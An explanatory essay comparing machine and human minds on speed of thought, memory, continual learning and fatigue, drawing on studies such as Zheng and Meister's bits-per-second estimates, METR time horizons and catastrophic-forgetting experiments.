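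The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, shows how a machine could surpass people in more than speed and memory. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because it stores the best route through each group of cities and never works it out twice. For 30 cities, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about 16 minutes, whereas checking every route would take 140 trillion years. If brains compute, "quality" need mean nothing more than better programming of this sort, but better programming can achieve what no realistic increase in speed could.

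To share the advantage, people would have to learn the program. A student can learn Held and Karp's method in an afternoon, but a chess master's sense of which moves deserve attention takes years to acquire, and the master can put only part of it into words. A machine's skill at choosing which ideas to try might be spread across billions of weights, with no shorter description that a person could study. Deutsch expects that people could always find the explanation behind such a skill and use it themselves. If no explanation were short enough for a person to hold in mind, people could connect themselves to the machine or consult it, but they could not learn to do what it does.

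## How much faster is machine thinking, and what does the speed buy?

Deutsch and his critics agree that a machine could think faster than a person, whatever else it could do. How much faster depends on what we measure. Machines look about ten million times faster if we compare hardware, but perhaps twenty times faster if we compare writing speeds.

### Why clock speed is not speed of thought

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a neuron's peak firing rate, about 200 times a second, with a processor's clock, which ticks about 2 billion times a second, or ten million times as fast. Most neurons rarely fire at their peak rate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the average firing rate in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few times a second, which would bring the ratio closer to a billion.

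But a single neuron signal or clock tick is not a thought. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion steps of arithmetic per token. A chip that did one step per tick, at 2 billion ticks a second, would take 70 seconds to produce a token. Real AI chips do hundreds of thousands of steps per tick, but they often wait for the weights to arrive from memory. Suppose each weight takes one byte and the memory delivers 3.5 trillion bytes a second. The chip can then go through all the weights 50 times a second, which limits a single conversation to about 50 tokens a second, even if the clock speed doubles.

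The brain makes up for slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. The brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*. A neuron needs at least about a millisecond to respond, so the brain can fit at most about 100 consecutive steps into that time, but about 10^14 connections between neurons can work in parallel. In 100 milliseconds, the model above writes five tokens. The tasks are different, but these times give no reason to think the machine is ten million times faster.

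### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured what people do, rather than what neurons do, in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second.

Typing may be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister separated perception from movement by looking at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65/5.5, or about 12 bits a second. Their estimates for all tasks range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so "10 bits" is only a rough figure. It is still tiny compared with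 the roughly one billion bits a second that the eyes take in.

Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Paradromics, a brain implant company, estimates the rate for body posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are recorded 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes 14 × 10 × log₂ 10, or about 465 bits a second. That calculation treats every joint as independent, although joints move together in predictable ways. It also counts movements that make no difference to the task, which Zheng and Meister deliberately leave out.

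*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the measure captures only the slowest and most compressed part of behaviour. A skilled cube solver decides to turn a face, and trained movements and touch complete the turn. Similarly, a few words can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's background knowledge. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches behaviour.

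The bigger problem for comparing minds is that the measure doesn't account for how good a choice is. A chess player who spends ten minutes picking one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than 0.01 bits a second. A player who moved at random after one second would lose the game but score 5 bits a second.

### Reading and writing

Commercial services commonly run large language models at 50 to 200 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so even 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, nearly 19 times as fast as the typist.

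Models take in text faster still, because they can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Zheng and Meister put human reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, which is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. At that rate, a person takes three to five hours to read a 100,000-word novel. A model can process it in well under a minute, though that speed doesn't measure how well it understands the book.

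These ratios exaggerate the difference when the task takes thought. The typist is copying, and people write far more slowly when composing an argument. Models also take longer on hard problems because they write out their reasoning before answering. At 50 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly seven minutes. If a person solves the same problem in ten minutes, the model is only 1.5 times as fast. Timing both on the same task, to the same standard, is therefore more informative.

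### When part of the work cannot go faster

Many tasks include waiting, for instance for an experiment to finish. Suppose a fraction s of a project's time goes on work that faster thinking cannot shorten, and a machine does everything else k times as fast. The project then takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time, so the overall speed-up is:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If s is 20% and k is 100, the new time is 0.2 + 0.008, and the project goes about 4.8 times as fast. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would raise that only to 4.98, and no further increase in thinking speed could raise it above 5.

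The law assumes that the machine does the same work as before. A fast machine could instead think more about which experiments to run. Suppose it does ten times as much thinking and this halves the number of experiments needed. The project then takes 0.1 of the original time for experiments and 0.08 for thinking, so it goes 5.6 times as fast, above the supposed limit of 5. The benefit of speed therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Simulation can stand in for many engineering tests. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

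The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, brought large gains in speed, but some of the work was slow to finish. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the machine about 33 times as fast in elapsed time.

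Much of this came from running up to 64 copies of Claude at the same time, not from the speed of each copy. Together they produced 690 million tokens for around $165,000. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged only about 11 tokens a second. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days. At that point none of the code worked, and Claude spent most of the remaining time fixing errors and getting the tests to pass. Even if the translation had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about nine days.

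The year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The task also suited a machine unusually well, because the new code closely followed the old and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks to show whether the translation worked. Even so, the port broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed, and in July Bun was still offering the Rust version only as a preview. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that it works in practice, as he found the unreleased version's number inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

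### Checking as a bottleneck

In ordinary companies, the slow part may be people checking the work. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

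AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46% rise to AI. Two other statistical methods gave rises of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods may understate an effect that grows with use. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

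The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also left written comments on fewer changes, about 21% compared with about 39% before. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, but that rate may not reflect faults nobody has noticed yet.

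Amdahl's law assumes that someone still does the slow part of the work. A company can get around it by doing less of that part, though this may lead to mistakes later. Organisations differ in how far they have done this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

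### Searching faster

Speed also helps less when each addition to a problem doubles the work. A planner that has to check every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so a planner k times as fast can handle only log₂ k more choices in the same time. Making the planner 1,000 times as fast would raise its limit from 40 choices to about 50.

Extra speed helps less in chess, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves. A program that checks every line can look slightly less than two moves further ahead, one by each player, if it runs a thousand times faster.

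For other problems, the work grows more slowly with size. Comparing every pair in a collection of n items takes roughly n² steps, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle a collection about 32 times as large in the same time. That would make a much more noticeable difference to someone sorting through medical records than looking two moves further ahead would to a chess player.

In chess, as in the travelling salesman problem, a better method can help more than a faster machine. Checking every line eight moves deep means examining about 2 trillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case it reaches the same decision after examining about 3 million positions, roughly 750,000 times fewer. People search very little. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, so their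 strength must come from knowing which moves to consider.

### Does more time to think give better answers?

Language models can turn speed into quality by reasoning for longer before they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils kept rising as the model used more computation, but each similar gain required several times as much computation as before. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%. An earlier model, GPT-4o, averaged 12%, but part of that gap is due to o1's training to reason at length.

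Longer reasoning can make models less accurate. Gema and colleagues found this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) on tasks that included simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details.

In 2024, human experts still gained much more from extra time than AI agents did. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

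Newer results suggest that this weakness has shrunk considerably. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. According to METR figures cited by Anthropic, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. An agent that made no use of extra time would be unlikely to complete such long tasks, though these figures don't show whether humans or agents would now be ahead on RE-Bench after 32 hours.

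Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

The 52 is the speedup of the finished code, not of Claude's work. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much. The company also ran the test on its own models and gives no human result beyond eight hours. The comparison with people is still striking, because a machine that was merely fast would reach a fourfold speedup sooner than a person and then might get stuck. Mythos Preview went much further, so it must have found improvements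 that the person did not find in a working day.

In another Anthropic project, agents spent a combined 800 hours on an AI safety problem and closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best one thought possible. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent about ten times as many hours as they did. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

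### Can speed alone bring new problems within reach?

Speed can matter when there is a deadline. A perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, and a driver who needs a minute to recognise a pedestrian cannot drive safely. Zheng and Meister mention that organisers let programs play the video game StarCraft against people only after slowing the programs to a human rate of action.

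Speed also makes it practical to do jobs that people could do but probably wouldn't, because they would take too long. Sumner says his team would never have rewritten Bun by hand, because that would have meant a year without fixing bugs or adding features. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

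Speed also helps when a solver has a small chance of success on each attempt and can recognise a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and almost 100% for a thousand. If p is one in a billion, a thousand attempts give only a one-in-a-million chance. If nobody can tell which attempt is right, producing more of them may not help.

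But a mind with Bostrom's speed superintelligence could spend some of its extra time looking for a method that raised p, as programmers did for chess, instead of repeating the same attempts. If good methods are close to what it already knows, a thousandfold speed-up might bring centuries of progress in a year. But if the search for a method doubles in size with every added choice, the same speed-up lets the mind handle only ten more choices.

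## Is machine memory a larger version of human memory?

People and language models each have several kinds of memory that do different jobs, and the kinds don't match up one to one. Deutsch counts memory, along with speed, as something a machine could simply have more of than people do, which is fair for a hard disk but less so for a language model.

### How people remember

Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about now, from long-term memory. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of working memory at about four items, but one item can contain several pieces of information. Someone who recognises the FBI, the CIA and the BBC in the letters F, B, I, C, I, A, B, B, C can remember them as three items instead of nine.

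Long-term memory includes memory for facts, events and skills, and these can fail separately. In 1953 surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could converse and remember his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He still got better from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he never remembered practising.

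According to an influential theory from 1995, the brain needs two learning systems because a single network can't easily learn quickly without disturbing what it has already learned. The hippocampus records an experience at once. It then replays the experience over weeks or longer, partly during sleep, and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly adjusts its connections. This transfer is called consolidation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that the hippocampus uses largely separate groups of neurons for separate memories, so a new memory does not automatically overwrite the others. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (Pattichis and Dovrolis, 2026) describes the result as a memory that makes new associations usable immediately, strengthens those that repetition confirms and lets the rest fade.

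### One new fact, a month later

A language model can keep information in its context window or in its weights, where facts and skills are mixed in the same numbers. Many systems also have a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database, which a surrounding program searches for passages to copy into the context window.

Suppose a chemist hears that zorvathine, a new metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. She holds the sentence in working memory for a few seconds, and it probably catches her attention because other metals do the opposite. Her hippocampus records it, and consolidation makes the memory more durable if she thinks about it again. A month later she may have forgotten the exact temperature. But if a colleague starts pouring liquid nitrogen into a zorvathine flask, she will probably remember unprompted that the flask could melt, and object.

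A model that reads the same sentence in a conversation can use it at once and quote the temperature exactly. Its weights do not change, so a new conversation a month later starts without the fact. The user could keep the old conversation open if it still fits in the model's context window. Otherwise, a program has to save the fact as a note, or the developers have to train it into the weights.

A note helps only if the program finds it when it is needed. A search for where to keep liquid nitrogen may miss a note about zorvathine, even if all the laboratory's flasks are made of it. Notes can hold lessons as well as facts. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models with fixed weights an external memory that turned each episode of work into short rules in plain language. Both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded more often over repeated trials, but did not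 improve without the memory. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which has an interest in the result.

Zorvathine comes from an experiment on training, the remaining route. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small models from the Qwen3 family on 20 invented facts, one after another. They then asked the models new questions. Some required recalling the fact itself, and others required using it, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. In one condition, the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats. In another, it gave 24 varied examples, including rewordings, consequences, and questions with answers.

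After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19. The model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when the fact was in its prompt, but its marking was more lenient and accepted answers that gave the fact without answering the question.

Repetition also taught the models to recite facts they could not use. Right after learning a fact this way, they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

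How well the models remembered an old fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught them later ones. After learning ten later facts from repeated statements, the models correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about the original fact, however they had first learned it. They correctly answered 44% to 48% when the later facts came as varied examples.

The models also forgot less than their answers suggested. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Yet it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating that fact. People also keep traces of what they cannot recall. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned a forgotten list faster than he had first learned it. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure whether their models relearn faster, so the two effects may have little in common.

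### Why new training destroys old skills

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 0. The first task is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The second task is to output 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network now does the second task perfectly, but outputs 0.5 instead of 1 on the first.

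The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 would perform both. Training that alternated between the tasks would move steadily towards those weights. Training on the second task alone stopped before reaching them because nothing in it penalised errors on the first.

Alternating old and new examples is therefore an obvious remedy. *CLaaS* (2026) describes two versions, one that stores old examples and one that has the model generate substitutes. Replay serves a similar purpose in the 1995 theory of the hippocampus. Another remedy, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for a correction but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. O'Neill and colleagues used this method in their main experiment, merging the added weights into the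 model after each fact, and the models still forgot more than half of the facts. Steering each new set of weights away from the directions used by earlier sets made no clear difference.

Greater size may not help either. *CLaaS* cites a 2025 study in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones, so a bigger network can hold more knowledge and still be worse at adding to it.

### Where the machine's memory really is larger

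Machines absorb far more text than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. A person reading 450 words a minute without a break would need nearly 50,000 years to read them. A model cannot recite all of that text, but *RADE* (2026) notes that researchers have recovered memorised training text from language models. A model is most likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage occurs many times in the training data.

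Machines also recall recent text more exactly than people do. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and a model can quote a clause from the middle of a contract after one reading. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the weights and the context window as two separate ways in which models' memory far exceeds human memory. It also compares the models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition Molaison had.

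Finding an exact phrase is the easiest thing to do with a long text, though. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test whose questions share almost no words with the sentences that answer them. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must name the character who has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

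Newer models can handle far longer texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported results on a test with up to a million tokens, in which a model has to find one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and reproduce the reply to it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. These are the developer's own figures, and the test depends more on careful copying than on the sort of inference NoLiMa requires.

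Part of the reason why length causes trouble is the way models look things up. To produce a token, a model gives every earlier token a relevance score and then takes a weighted average of the information stored for each, with weights proportional to e raised to the score. If one useful token scores s points higher than each of n others, its share of the total is:

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s at 7, the useful token gets about 52% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only about 1% among 100,000. A model can compensate by learning to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply. Raising s to 14, for example, increases the share among 100,000 to 92%. Real models do many such lookups in sequence, so the formula does not predict their test scores, but it shows why a longer window is useful only if the model also gets better at selecting from it.

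### Is the context window a working memory?

A million-token context window is more like a document lying open on a desk than like human working memory. The chemist could also have a million words in front of her, and she would still be able to think about only a few of them at once. So comparing the million tokens with Cowan's four items doesn't show that the machine's working memory is 250,000 times as large.

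Haznitrama and colleagues divide working memory into maintenance (holding on to information) and manipulation (selecting and updating it to reach a goal). Their box search tested the models only on manipulation, because the models always had a record of their earlier moves.

The best models matched or beat the human participants when the boxes were presented as text. With images, the stronger models mostly lost track of which boxes they had already ruled out, while weaker ones also made more basic mistakes, such as naming boxes that did not exist. In the card-sorting test, weaker models working from images often found the right rule but then failed to stick to it, or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. All the evidence was still in the context window, so a larger window would not have helped them.

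Haznitrama and colleagues also cite research that found similar working memory capacity in people and GPT-4 on the n-back test, in which the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-4 had every letter available, so any limit on its performance must have come from how it used them. The same score can therefore reflect limited storage in a person and a different limitation in a model. Zhou and colleagues left working memory out of their scales because they considered the concept not very informative about AI systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues included it in their test of AGI.

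### How much experience does each need?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Llama 3.1's training text was more than 100,000 times as large. By Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, this difference counts heavily against the model.

One reply is that children learn from more than words. Zheng and Meister estimate that the eyes take in about a billion bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 16,000 hours before turning four, which comes to about 6 × 10^16 bits, more than 100 times the content of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bits add no new information. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently. The senses may explain much of what children know about objects and space, but they can't explain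 most of the gap in language.

Another reply is that evolution did much of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each one, as a file of weights does for a network. It could still specify a very good way of learning and a readiness to notice faces, voices and causes. In that case, evolution's contribution would be more like engineers' design of a network and its training method than like the training text. A child would still learn more efficiently than a network, but would have inherited part of that advantage.

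A model can use a new fact after reading it once in its prompt, as quickly as any person. Models learn less efficiently when they have to store facts in their weights. Even with 24 examples per fact, O'Neill's models answered less than half the questions about earlier facts. A person can hear a fact once and be able to use it both immediately and a month later.

### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means continuing to learn during use, after training, without losing what one already knows. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed it at a summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans, says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that he named it when asked what current systems lack to be "a kind of general intelligence". He said that developers train these systems and then "they're kind of frozen and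 put out into the world" (Mathrubhumi, 2026). NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* lists this limitation as the first of three major weaknesses he described.

Other researchers expected a quick solution. Transformer reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called the problem less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Much of the excitement was about Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it probably just makes a model forget a little less. The largest model that used it had 1.3 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a leading commercial model.

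Results published in July 2026 show partial remedies, each with a weakness. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning (2026)* compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, which had to learn to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. A method that rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the biology stage. Only one method, which trained each new version of the model to stay close to the previous one, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

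That stability was a drawback when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to test whether the model could learn the changed facts and keep the rest. The methods that best preserved old knowledge were poor at replacing outdated facts. The researchers call this failure "catastrophic memorizing". Trial-and-error training with rewards handled the changes better, but it was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

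These experiments used small, freely available models, so they are weak evidence of what the largest companies can do privately. Some models' weights already change while people use them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described updating its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", though he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Developers' behaviour is some evidence that the problem remains. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that they were paying for special training environments to teach models skills such as using Excel. He argued that this approach would make no sense if models were close to learning as people do.

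Changing the weights may matter less than all this suggests. *RADE* argues that the needs grouped under continual learning arise on different timescales, and that weight changes should be rarer than other updates and come with tests for lost abilities. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that further scaling of existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day at work would fill a million-token window in 25 days, so a window ten times as long would hold most of a year on the job. But a year of transcripts would amount to a year of experience only if the model could draw general lessons from them, and the results on long texts give some reason to doubt that it can.

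### Would solving it leave only a difference of degree?

A bare model with fixed weights cannot keep anything it learns while in use. People can, so by Adler's definition the two differ in kind. However, this difference comes from design, like the calculator's inability to play chess. Developers fix the weights on purpose, partly because a model that learned from every conversation could pick up bad behaviour from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that such a model might also forget its safety training. Once developers let the weights change, the model differs from a person in how much it loses with each update, which is a difference of degree.

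A small difference in that amount can have large effects. Suppose a system learns one fact at a time, and each new fact leaves every older one with a probability r of surviving. In the long run, the number of facts it knows settles at about:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.96, the system never knows more than about 25 facts, however long it studies. If r is 0.9999, it can hold 10,000. This would be a threshold difference, though an observer who saw only the first system might conclude that it could not build up knowledge at all, when it was only forgetting 4% of what it knew at each step.

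Molaison's case also counts against treating continual learning as the essence of intelligence. He lost most of his ability to store new facts and events, yet his IQ after the operation was above average, and nobody thought he now had a different kind of mind. But he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation, and he could still learn new skills after it, which a language model with fixed weights cannot do without notes.

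In Liu's view, a system with human-level learning would have to do more than remember. It would also have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered and work out what problem it was trying to solve. In most of the experiments described here, people chose the facts, prepared the examples and decided when training should start, so a model could remember all of those facts perfectly and still depend on people to decide what was worth learning.

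## What changes when a mind does not tire and can be copied?

Language models do not get tired, and their developers can run many copies of one model at once. Both facts affect how much work a machine can do and how its mistakes spread, though neither makes a single answer better.

### What fatigue does to people

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first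 15.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance over time one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one view, that observers mostly become more cautious about reporting a signal rather than worse at seeing it. Suppose a radar operator reports 90% of submarines and 20% of harmless blips, and an hour later reports 75% and 7%. By the standard measure of sensitivity, she can still tell them apart about as well as before, but she now needs more evidence before she reports a submarine. If that is what usually happens, tiredness reduces people's performance more than their competence.

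People make more mistakes when they lose sleep. In *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, rested people gave 98.65% correct responses on a test of alertness. After going without sleep they gave 95.77%, so their error rate roughly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.2%. After recovering they gave 99.26%. In *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*, just one night with three hours in bed impaired people's vigilance and working memory the next day, but not their ability to switch between tasks.

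A short test can miss mental fatigue. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, people built up a sleep debt over an ordinary week. On Friday, they had no more lapses of attention than well-rested people in the first ten minutes of a reaction test, but clearly more in the last ten.

### How machines fail over long tasks

A model's weights stay fixed in use, so it will handle the ten-thousandth request of the day as well as the first. Its performance can still fall within one long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and any error ruins the result, it succeeds only 37% of the time. If it corrects half of its errors, it succeeds 61% of the time.

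A model's errors can also lead to more errors, because its earlier output stays in its context window. Akshit Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models made more mistakes on later steps when their context already contained their own mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to this. The effect resembles fatigue in that performance gets worse as the work goes on, but a developer can remedy it without rest, by deleting the faulty text and restarting the model from the last good step.

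### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how agents cope with longer tasks. To calculate it, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve, which we can write as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

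Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only if you know the previous ones.

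The measure has considerable limits. Its tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have answers that a program can check. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks lack a valid human time, so METR uses an expert's figure, and that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

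By mid-2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. It published new results in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The November update also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

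Horizons on everyday work also seem to be much shorter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates that in October 2026 agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones without human help. An agent with a horizon of a working week on such tasks would do far better. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's figures are still rising, though, from 23% and 13% in March.

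### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its chance of success then follows the same law as radioactive decay:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to finish a two-day project. To find the 80% horizon, set p(t) to 0.8:

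t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

So the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. The model fit the data roughly, which Ord took as a sign that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

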